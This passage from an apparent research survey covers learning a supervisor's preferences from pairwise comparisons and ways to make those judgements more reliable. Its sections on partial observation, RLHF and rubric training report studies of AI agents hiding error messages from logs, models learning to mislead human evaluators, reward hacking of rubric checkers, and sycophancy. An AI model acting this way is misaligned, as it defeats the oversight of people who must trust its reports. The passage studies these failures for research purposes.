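Repeating every question is wasteful, though. A learner can instead adjust the probability of each candidate after every answer and move on to a new question. An answer that is right 70% of the time carries at most 0.12 bits of information, so this takes at least about 170 answers. A good method can come close to that number if it knows p and can ask any yes-or-no question.

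Making the difference larger can help even more. Suppose the learner offers the reader 3.2 points of brevity for one point of accuracy. The exchange is worth 0.64 − 0.6 = 0.04, so under Bradley–Terry with β = 1, the reader accepts 51% of the time. Offering 9.6 points of brevity for three of accuracy raises the gain to 0.12 and the acceptance rate to 53%. Both questions cut the candidate set along the same plane, but the larger exchange needs about 2,600 repeats instead of 23,000. This assumes that the objective is a weighted sum and that drafts can differ this much.

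### Errors that repetition can't remove

Repeating a question corrects wrong answers only if the person is right more often than wrong and makes errors independently each time. If a reader misses a false claim in a fluent report and so prefers that report to an accurate one, asking 58 times will produce the same wrong answer each time, and the learner will become more confident in it. Asking other people helps if they make different mistakes. But if 60% of them miss the false claim, a larger survey only makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

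*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) tests a reward-learning method against several kinds of simulated error. Some answers are accidentally reversed, and asking the same question several times would correct those. Others are short-sighted, giving too much weight to one part of a robot's movement. People who judge this way make the same mistake each time they are asked, so the learner needs a better model of how people judge, or a different question.

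The mistake may also be in the learner's assumptions. If people judge by regret, as Knox and colleagues argue, a learner that assumes they judge by total reward will misinterpret correct answers, and more answers would only make it more confident in the wrong objective.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues raise the more basic problem that an answer may not express a preference at all. They point to sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered without having an opinion, made up a preference on the spot from cues in the context, or understood the same question differently. They argue that these failures are common in the value judgements that matter most for training AI systems, and that researchers should check whether answers are real preferences before combining them.

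Changing the question can expose some of these errors. If a person's choice changes when the responses are reordered or the wording is slightly altered, it probably reflects those cues. But a stable misconception can lead to the same answer despite these changes, and only outside evidence, such as a check of the facts, can reveal it.

### Choosing comparisons for language models

Active learning has had mixed results for language models. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models respond to each prompt. A reward model estimated how good each response was and how uncertain that estimate was, and a selection rule used these estimates to choose two responses for an AI judge to compare. The researchers then used the comparisons to fine-tune a language model with DPO and to train a separate reward model.

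The table shows the improvement in percentage points. The starting model averaged 50.6% on four benchmarks of skills such as mathematics and following instructions, and scored 29.0% on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

| Which two responses the rule picks | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Two at random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| The pair with the most uncertain comparison | +1.6 | +29.7 |
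| Two that are probably among the best | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| One probably good and one probably bad | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| The pair that could have the largest gap | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| One from a large model and one from a small one, with no judging | +13.7 | +10.0 |

Picking pairs with large gaps worked best overall. The fine-tuned model did better with 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs than with 60,000 random ones. Reward models benefited less, needing about 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset. Picking the most uncertain comparisons worked worse than random selection for fine-tuning and about as well for reward models.

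DPO uses each pair as an example of what to do and what to avoid, and a clear contrast is a better example than a close call. This would explain why the result seems to contradict the idea that a learner should ask about what it doesn't know. The last row supports this explanation. The method there uses no judgements and assumes that the large model's response is better, yet it gave the best fine-tuned model. The fine-tuning gains are therefore weak evidence about how to discover what a person wants. The reward model is a better test of that, and the same shortcut produced a much worse one than random pairs did.

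The method reduces only the number of judgements needed, and generating 30 responses to every prompt takes a great deal of computing. The pairs came from an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much time the method would save people.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from choosing which responses to compare. The models had up to 7 billion parameters and generated new responses for AI judges to compare as training went on. The selection rule chose the prompts on which the model's responses were most unpredictable, then the pairs of responses with the largest predicted gap. Models trained with this rule didn't consistently win more comparisons than models trained with random selection, and each round took about 20 times as long.

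Active selection did help in one case where training was fragile. When Gemma-2B, a small model, learned to avoid harmful responses from random pairs, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 10 to 12 points because some runs collapsed, but with active selection it hardly changed. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, and larger models may behave differently.

The two studies may be compatible. The first used responses from 30 models of very different quality, so there were large gaps to find. The second used only responses from the model in training, which were probably more alike.

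Active selection has more theoretical support when the goal is to estimate quality. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves a bound on the number of labels that depends on the responses available instead of the worst case, and reports more accurate reward models than earlier methods. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) studies how to choose which AI model should answer each prompt. It proves that comparing models uniformly at random can be inefficient, and that favouring the comparisons that contribute most to the remaining uncertainty is close to the best possible.

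### Pairs made from the best of N

Developers often create comparisons by generating N responses to a prompt, choosing the best, and pairing it with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* that a larger N has two opposite effects.

It increases the margin, which is the gap in reward that the model learns between two responses. Let F be the share of the generating model's responses that are no better than a given one. In a simplified version where the rejected response is drawn separately, with many possible responses, the learned margin is about

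(N − 1) × ln(F₁/F₂).

For responses better than 90% and 60% of the others, the margin is 0.41 when N = 2 and 6.1 when N = 16. A larger margin makes estimation errors less likely to reverse the order. However, the margin depends only on N and the responses' ranks, so it doesn't measure strength of preference.

A larger N also reduces connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter later. If connectivity is low, two reward models can rank nearly all the training pairs the same way and still rank other pairs differently. The best of two responses falls in the worse half of the range 25% of the time, but the best of 16 does so only about once in 65,000 times, so the data contain almost no comparisons between two mediocre responses. If developers always pair the best response with the worst, nearly every comparison is between the same two extremes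 as N grows.

This may explain the last row of the previous table. Pairing a large model with a small one produces wide gaps but little variety, which is bad for training a reward model.

Pukdee and colleagues conclude that N should be large when judgements are scarce and small when they are plentiful. In a synthetic test, larger N was better with few comparisons, but with 131,072 comparisons, N = 2 was up to ten percentage points more accurate than N = 8. On real prompts, with another reward model as the judge, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. Larger N never did worse than smaller N on these prompts, but its advantage disappeared as the data grew.

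The saving depends on how people choose the best response. A tournament among N responses takes N − 1 comparisons, not the maximum of log₂ N that Pukdee and colleagues give, which is the number of rounds. With N = 16, each choice takes 15 comparisons, so the 2,048 pairs would require 30,720, nearly four times the 8,192 needed with N = 2. A large N saves human effort only if people can pick out the best response quickly, as they might with a page of images.

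Developers can also change which responses they generate. The margin between two responses grows when more of the others fall between them in quality, so it helps to generate more responses in the quality range where the reward model needs to tell them apart. In a safety test, where the reward model had to separate harmful responses from acceptable ones, including more low-scoring responses improved accuracy, and including more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. Including more high-scoring responses also reduced accuracy for school mathematics, because the useful distinction was between correct solutions and plausible wrong ones.

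## Supervising AI systems whose work people cannot grade precisely

Suppose an AI agent writes research reports for a supervisor who cares about 20 qualities, such as accuracy, choice of sources and clarity. The supervisor can't reliably mark a report out of 100 but can say which of two is better. The results in earlier sections give an estimate of how many of these comparisons it would take to learn how much weight the supervisor gives each quality.

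By the earlier estimates, narrowing each of 20 weights to a fiftieth of its range takes at least 113 answers with any method. Cutting through the centre of gravity takes at most 171, and using the inscribed ellipsoid takes at most 1,526, or about 590 by the stronger guarantee.

Those estimates assume that every answer is correct. If each answer is right 70% of the time, the repetition formula from the previous section implies that each question must be asked 122 times for 99% confidence that all 171 majority answers are right. That is about 20,900 answers in total.

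| Method | Answers, if never wrong | Answers, if right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any method | 113 | About 950 |
| Centre of gravity | 171 | About 20,900 |
| Inscribed ellipsoid, using 1 − 1/r | 1,526 | About 229,000 |

At 30 pairs of reports a day, one person would need six days to give 171 answers and about 700 days to give 20,900. A method that updates its estimate after every answer, instead of repeating each question, could bring the number of answers much closer to 950.

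### Where the calculation departs from practice

The calculation assumes that the list of 20 qualities is complete and the learner knows how each report scores on all of them. In an inequality such as 2a + t > 4b, the 2 is how many points more accurate one report is than the other, so the learner can't write the inequality if nobody can tell how accurate the reports are. Developers can use a language model's learned features instead, but Liu and colleagues list models with up to 12,288 features, which raises the lower limit to about 69,000 answers. The features also have no names, so the supervisor can't look through them for a missing quality.

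The second assumption is that one person answers every question and always wants the same thing. In *DEER* (2025), a benchmark of expert research reports, pairs of human graders agreed 79% of the time. If they all wanted the same thing and erred independently, each would be right about 88% of the time, and the 171 cuts would take 5,800 answers instead of 20,900. But graders who valued different things could also agree 79% of the time without making any mistakes, and then there would be no single set of weights to find.

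The learner must also be free to choose its questions. An agent can write many reports, but it may have no pair that differs in the particular mixture of 20 qualities that a central cut requires. Such pairs are also hard to judge, so 70% may be too high.

An AI judge could answer many more questions than a person, though less reliably. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) asked experts to rank three reports on each of 120 questions, and its AI judge gave exactly the same ranking 61% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing. The researchers had tuned the judge on reports about the same questions, so it might do worse on new ones.

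Failures of these three assumptions slow learning or limit what the supervisor can learn. The fourth assumption, that errors aren't systematic, is more important. A supervisor who can't say how much better one report is can often convey it another way, for example by choosing between gambles. No similar method helps if the supervisor reliably prefers the worse report, and repeating the question only reinforces the mistake. The learner could reverse the wrong answers if it could identify them, but it can't do that from the answers alone.

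### When the supervisor sees only part of the work

People usually judge an agent by what it shows them, which may leave out much of what it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators who answer honestly but have to guess about what they can't see.

In one of their examples, an agent installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1, and then tries to install a second piece of software. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The evaluator reads only the log, and the agent can add a command that keeps error messages out of it. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures, so suppose they subtract 6 instead of 5.

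| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second installation succeeded | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
| It failed and the agent logged the error | One success and one failure | −4 | −4 |
| It failed and the agent hid the error | One success | −5 | −2 |

The last figure is a guess. When only the driver appears in the log, the agent may have hidden a failure, for a total of −5, or stopped after the driver, for a total of 1. An evaluator who thinks these equally likely values the log at −2.

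If the second installation works half the time, logging openly is worth 3.5 on average and hiding errors is worth 3.0. To the evaluator, logging openly still appears to be worth 3.5, but hiding errors appears to be worth 4.5, so training teaches the agent to hide errors. Under Bradley–Terry with β = 1, the evaluator prefers the hidden failure to the open failure 88% of the time. With the full facts, the same person would prefer the open failure 73% of the time.

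A more suspicious evaluator would avoid this mistake. In this example, the agent no longer benefits from hiding errors once the evaluator thinks a silent log has more than an 83% chance of concealing a failure. But suspicion can cause a different mistake. Suppose the second installation works only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the driver. An evaluator who is 90% sure that silence conceals a failure will value stopping at −4.4 instead of 1. The agent then learns to attempt the installation openly, which gives the evaluator nothing to suspect but is worth only −2.5.

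Lang and colleagues prove that training can go wrong in only two ways when the same events always produce the same log. Suppose training selects a policy that isn't truly optimal over one that is. Compared with the optimal policy, the selected one looks better while leading the evaluator to overestimate it more, gives up real value so that the evaluator underestimates it less, or does both.

A learner given an exact model of what the evaluator sees and believes can correct for some of this. In four tests with a simulated evaluator, ordinary learning chose the wrong action every time, while the corrected version chose the right one in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. The corrected version failed in the example above because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent has turned off error messages. The evaluator's answers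 therefore reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. An objective that puts an enormous value on succeeding with error messages turned off fits every answer, and the best action under that objective is to hide errors.

Readers have a similar problem when a research report mentions no contrary evidence. The agent may have looked and found none, not looked, or found some and left it out. In a small study, *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read 29 matched pairs of AI sessions and tried to tell from the text alone whether the AI had complied with its instructions. Their majority vote identified none of the 15 compliant responses. The task was deliberately difficult, so the result doesn't show how often people fail in ordinary work.

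### When training makes mistakes harder to see

Even a supervisor who sees everything may miss an error, and training can make errors easier to miss. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this by having people evaluate language models before and after training the models on reward models or other stand-ins for human judgement.

In the reading comprehension task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to check an answer and the model's argument for it against a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could run their own tests. The researchers trained one reading comprehension model on judgements about similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests, because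 evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple ones.

| Measure | Reading, similar arguments | Reading, general preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approvals, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong judgements before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Wrong judgements after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | – |
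| Wrong outputs accepted after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 18.3 points higher |

People approved the models' work more often, although it hardly became more accurate. The reading models learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to make consistent arguments with subtle flaws. The programming model learned to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests and were harder to read.

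The 58.5% in the table is especially worrying because each reading question had only two possible answers, so evaluators did worse than a coin toss. On many questions, a majority vote would have made things worse. The models had only about 7 billion parameters and the evaluators were short of time, so these exact rates may not apply to current systems or to unhurried experts. The cause is more general, though, because training rewards whatever people approve. That is probably how user feedback contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy.

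Recent agents produce convincing reports that are wrong. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests AI scientists in simulated laboratories whose designers know the correct answers. Of 126 reports, 43 were correct and 69 were plausible but wrong. The researchers deliberately included more failed runs than successful ones, so these counts don't show how often agents usually fail. On 19 of the 21 tasks with both kinds of report, every correct report scored higher than every wrong one. A supervisor of real research doesn't know the answers, so can't use them to design such a scoring system.

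### Making the answers more reliable

#### Yes-or-no checks

One remedy is to break the judgement into a rubric, a list of yes-or-no checks such as "gives a source for every figure". In the 20-quality example, these checks could supply the scores that the calculation assumed, although the supervisor would still have to choose the weights or teach them through comparisons. For training, developers usually have an AI model apply the checks, and they reward each response according to the weighted share of checks it passes.

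Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models this way on medical and scientific questions, with a weak or strong AI checker. They measured the share of newly awarded passes on individual checks that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With the weak checker, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong checker, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Typical mistakes were accepting half of a two-part requirement and giving credit for something the response only implied.

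A strong checker can't fix a flawed rubric. In medicine, judges using the rubric preferred the responses of the model trained with the strong checker to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts, but judges of the same quality without the rubric preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for including something, and only 9% for being correct or leaving something out. Listing every way a response could mislead is much harder than listing what it should mention. All the judges were AI models, so they may share blind spots.

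Adding up the checks also lets a response make up for a serious omission with easy extras. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compared the usual sum with a method that puts related checks into groups. A group counts only if the response passes every check in it and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. Suppose three equally weighted checks cover whether an answer tells the patient to call an ambulance, drink fluids and rest. An answer that omits only the ambulance still earns two-thirds of the points under a sum, but none if the three checks form a group.

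The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter medical model. The first column gives its score on the kind of rubric used in training. The second gives its score on criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. An AI judge assigned both scores.

| Model | Rubric score | Physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on summed checks | 32.1 | 26.0 |
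| Trained on grouped checks | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping helped, but the untrained model still did best on the physicians' criteria. The model trained on summed checks answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the two criteria for that case. Cutting the answers by 42% did not change the score on the physicians' criteria, so length wasn't the main cause of the lower score. Summed checks did less harm in writing and dialogue, where judges without a rubric preferred the trained model.

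A supervisor who uses a rubric should therefore reject a report that has a serious fault, not just lower its score. Keeping some criteria out of training also makes sense, because only the held-out criteria revealed the damage here.

#### More judges

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of repeated AI judges, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. It was 0.94 to 0.97 in one family of models and 0.66 to 0.71 in another. The average of n judges with a correlation of ρ is only as precise as that of

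n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With ρ = 0.7, the 122 repeats in the 20-quality example are worth only 1.4 independent answers.

Combining different models didn't make their errors independent either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three AI judges repeated 82 of 83 confident errors by another judge. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which tests AI judges on pairs of research reports, likewise finds that combining judges doesn't remove the most common kind of failure. In one case, a judge said that a genuine figure in one report was fabricated but didn't object to the same figure in the other.

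#### Critiques and evidence

An AI critic can point out possible faults for the supervisor to check. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a critic that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. People confirmed 263 (83%) of the 316 mistakes it reported, and it found 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had planted. A supervisor can investigate a false alarm, but it is harder to interpret a report in which the critic finds nothing. If half of all reports contain one serious mistake, and the critic finds 60% of these mistakes and raises no false alarms, a report that it passes still has a 29% chance of containing a serious mistake.

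Critics can also notice things that people miss. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. The top-rated human reviewer's points were correct 92.3% of the time. The AI reviewers' rates were 6 to 10 percentage points lower, but they raised more significant issues.

How the supervisor receives help also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people who checked single sentences from an AI system's responses. On 1,918 sentences, an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and a majority vote of people 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI fact-checker was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

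The researchers then tried nine kinds of assistance on the difficult sentences. Showing people the AI's search results and quotations raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, and no other kind clearly helped. When people also saw the AI's verdict with its reasoning or confidence, they tended to follow it even when it was wrong. The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy with majority votes from people who saw only the evidence.

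The benefit didn't last. After the same pool of people had practised, they reached 82.7% accuracy across all the sentences without help. On the difficult ones, the evidence no longer made a difference, and showing the verdict, reasoning and confidence made people less accurate. A supervisor would have to keep testing whether the assistance still helps.

#### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with judges who weren't experts on the topics, and arranged for about half of them to begin with a mistaken belief. Each side made three short arguments, and the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser arguing for one answer made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

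Debate raised average accuracy above 50%, the point beyond which repeating a question starts to help. If every answer in the 20-quality example were right 57.6% of the time, the 171 cuts would still take about 144,000 answers. A weighted vote among several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The benefit of debate depends on who is judging and how. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. Jain and colleagues found no benefit for people when each side spoke only once. Debate may also be useful during training. Carro and colleagues credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that debate training reduces exploitation of AI judges' errors.

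Of these aids, the best supported for supervising research reports are showing people the evidence without a verdict and sending them the cases where the AI is unsure. But that support comes from experiments on single sentences. None of these experiments tested whether assistance helps people compare long reports.

### Choosing when several objectives remain

Even reliable answers usually leave several objectives possible. Most methods pick one that fits the answers and act as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli recommend the choice whose largest possible loss is smallest, as described in the section on strength of preference. In symbols, they choose the x that minimises

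max over all remaining objectives R of loss(R, x).

Suppose the supervisor's answers have determined everything except the relative weights of evidence and originality. The weight on evidence, w, is between 0.2 and 0.8, and the weight on originality is 1 − w. The agent has three settings.

| Setting | Evidence | Originality | Value if w = 0.2 | Value if w = 0.8 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
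| Careful | 9 | 3 | 4.2 | 7.8 | 3.6 |
| Bold | 3 | 9 | 7.8 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Mixed | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0.8 |

A learner that happened to pick w = 0.75 would choose the careful setting and could lose 3.6. A learner using the worst-case rule would choose the mixed setting, which can lose at most 0.8 compared with the best setting.

Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the feedback. It depends on what the supervisor wants to do. If the supervisor wants to know how much better the careful setting is than the bold one, the difference could be anything from −3.6 to 3.6. The best guess is 0, which could be wrong by 3.6. The supervisor can therefore use the same feedback to choose a setting if a loss of 1 is acceptable, but can learn almost nothing from it about the gap between the careful and bold settings.

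If the largest loss is too high, the supervisor has to collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee. The rule can also be too cautious, because it gives an implausible objective as much influence as a likely one. A supervisor who knows how likely each objective is could minimise the average loss instead.

The guarantee holds only if the true objective is still among the candidates, and an answer that points the wrong way may have removed it. Partial observation is a separate problem. In the installation example, succeeding with error messages turned off could be arbitrarily valuable, so the possible loss has no limit unless the designer sets one. Comparing more logs won't reduce that loss, but showing the evaluator which commands the agent ran would.

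### Signs that the supervisor has learned too little

- The remaining candidates recommend different actions, and the worst-case loss is more than the supervisor can accept. With neural reward models, the supervisor can train several on the same answers and see whether they choose the same report. If they don't, the answers haven't settled the matter. If they do, they may still all have learned from the same misleading answers.
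- No candidate fits the answers. The list may lack a quality, the answers may come from people who want different things, or some may be wrong.
- A full investigation reverses the supervisor's judgement. Lang and colleagues suggest combining cheap judgements with a few expensive ones from people who can see everything. If 59 randomly chosen comparisons produce no reversals, the supervisor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, provided the investigators are right. The sample has to come from the current agent, because further training can change how often its reports mislead.
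- The training score keeps rising while a better judge's score doesn't. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for this every 20 training steps, using a stronger judge from another model family and questions unlike those in training. In the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak checker's scores went on rising to about the end of training, although the panel's had already peaked. Another measure did show when to stop, without any outside judge. It compares how likely the model is to write its rubric-guided responses with and without the rubric in front of it, and within each run it had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores.
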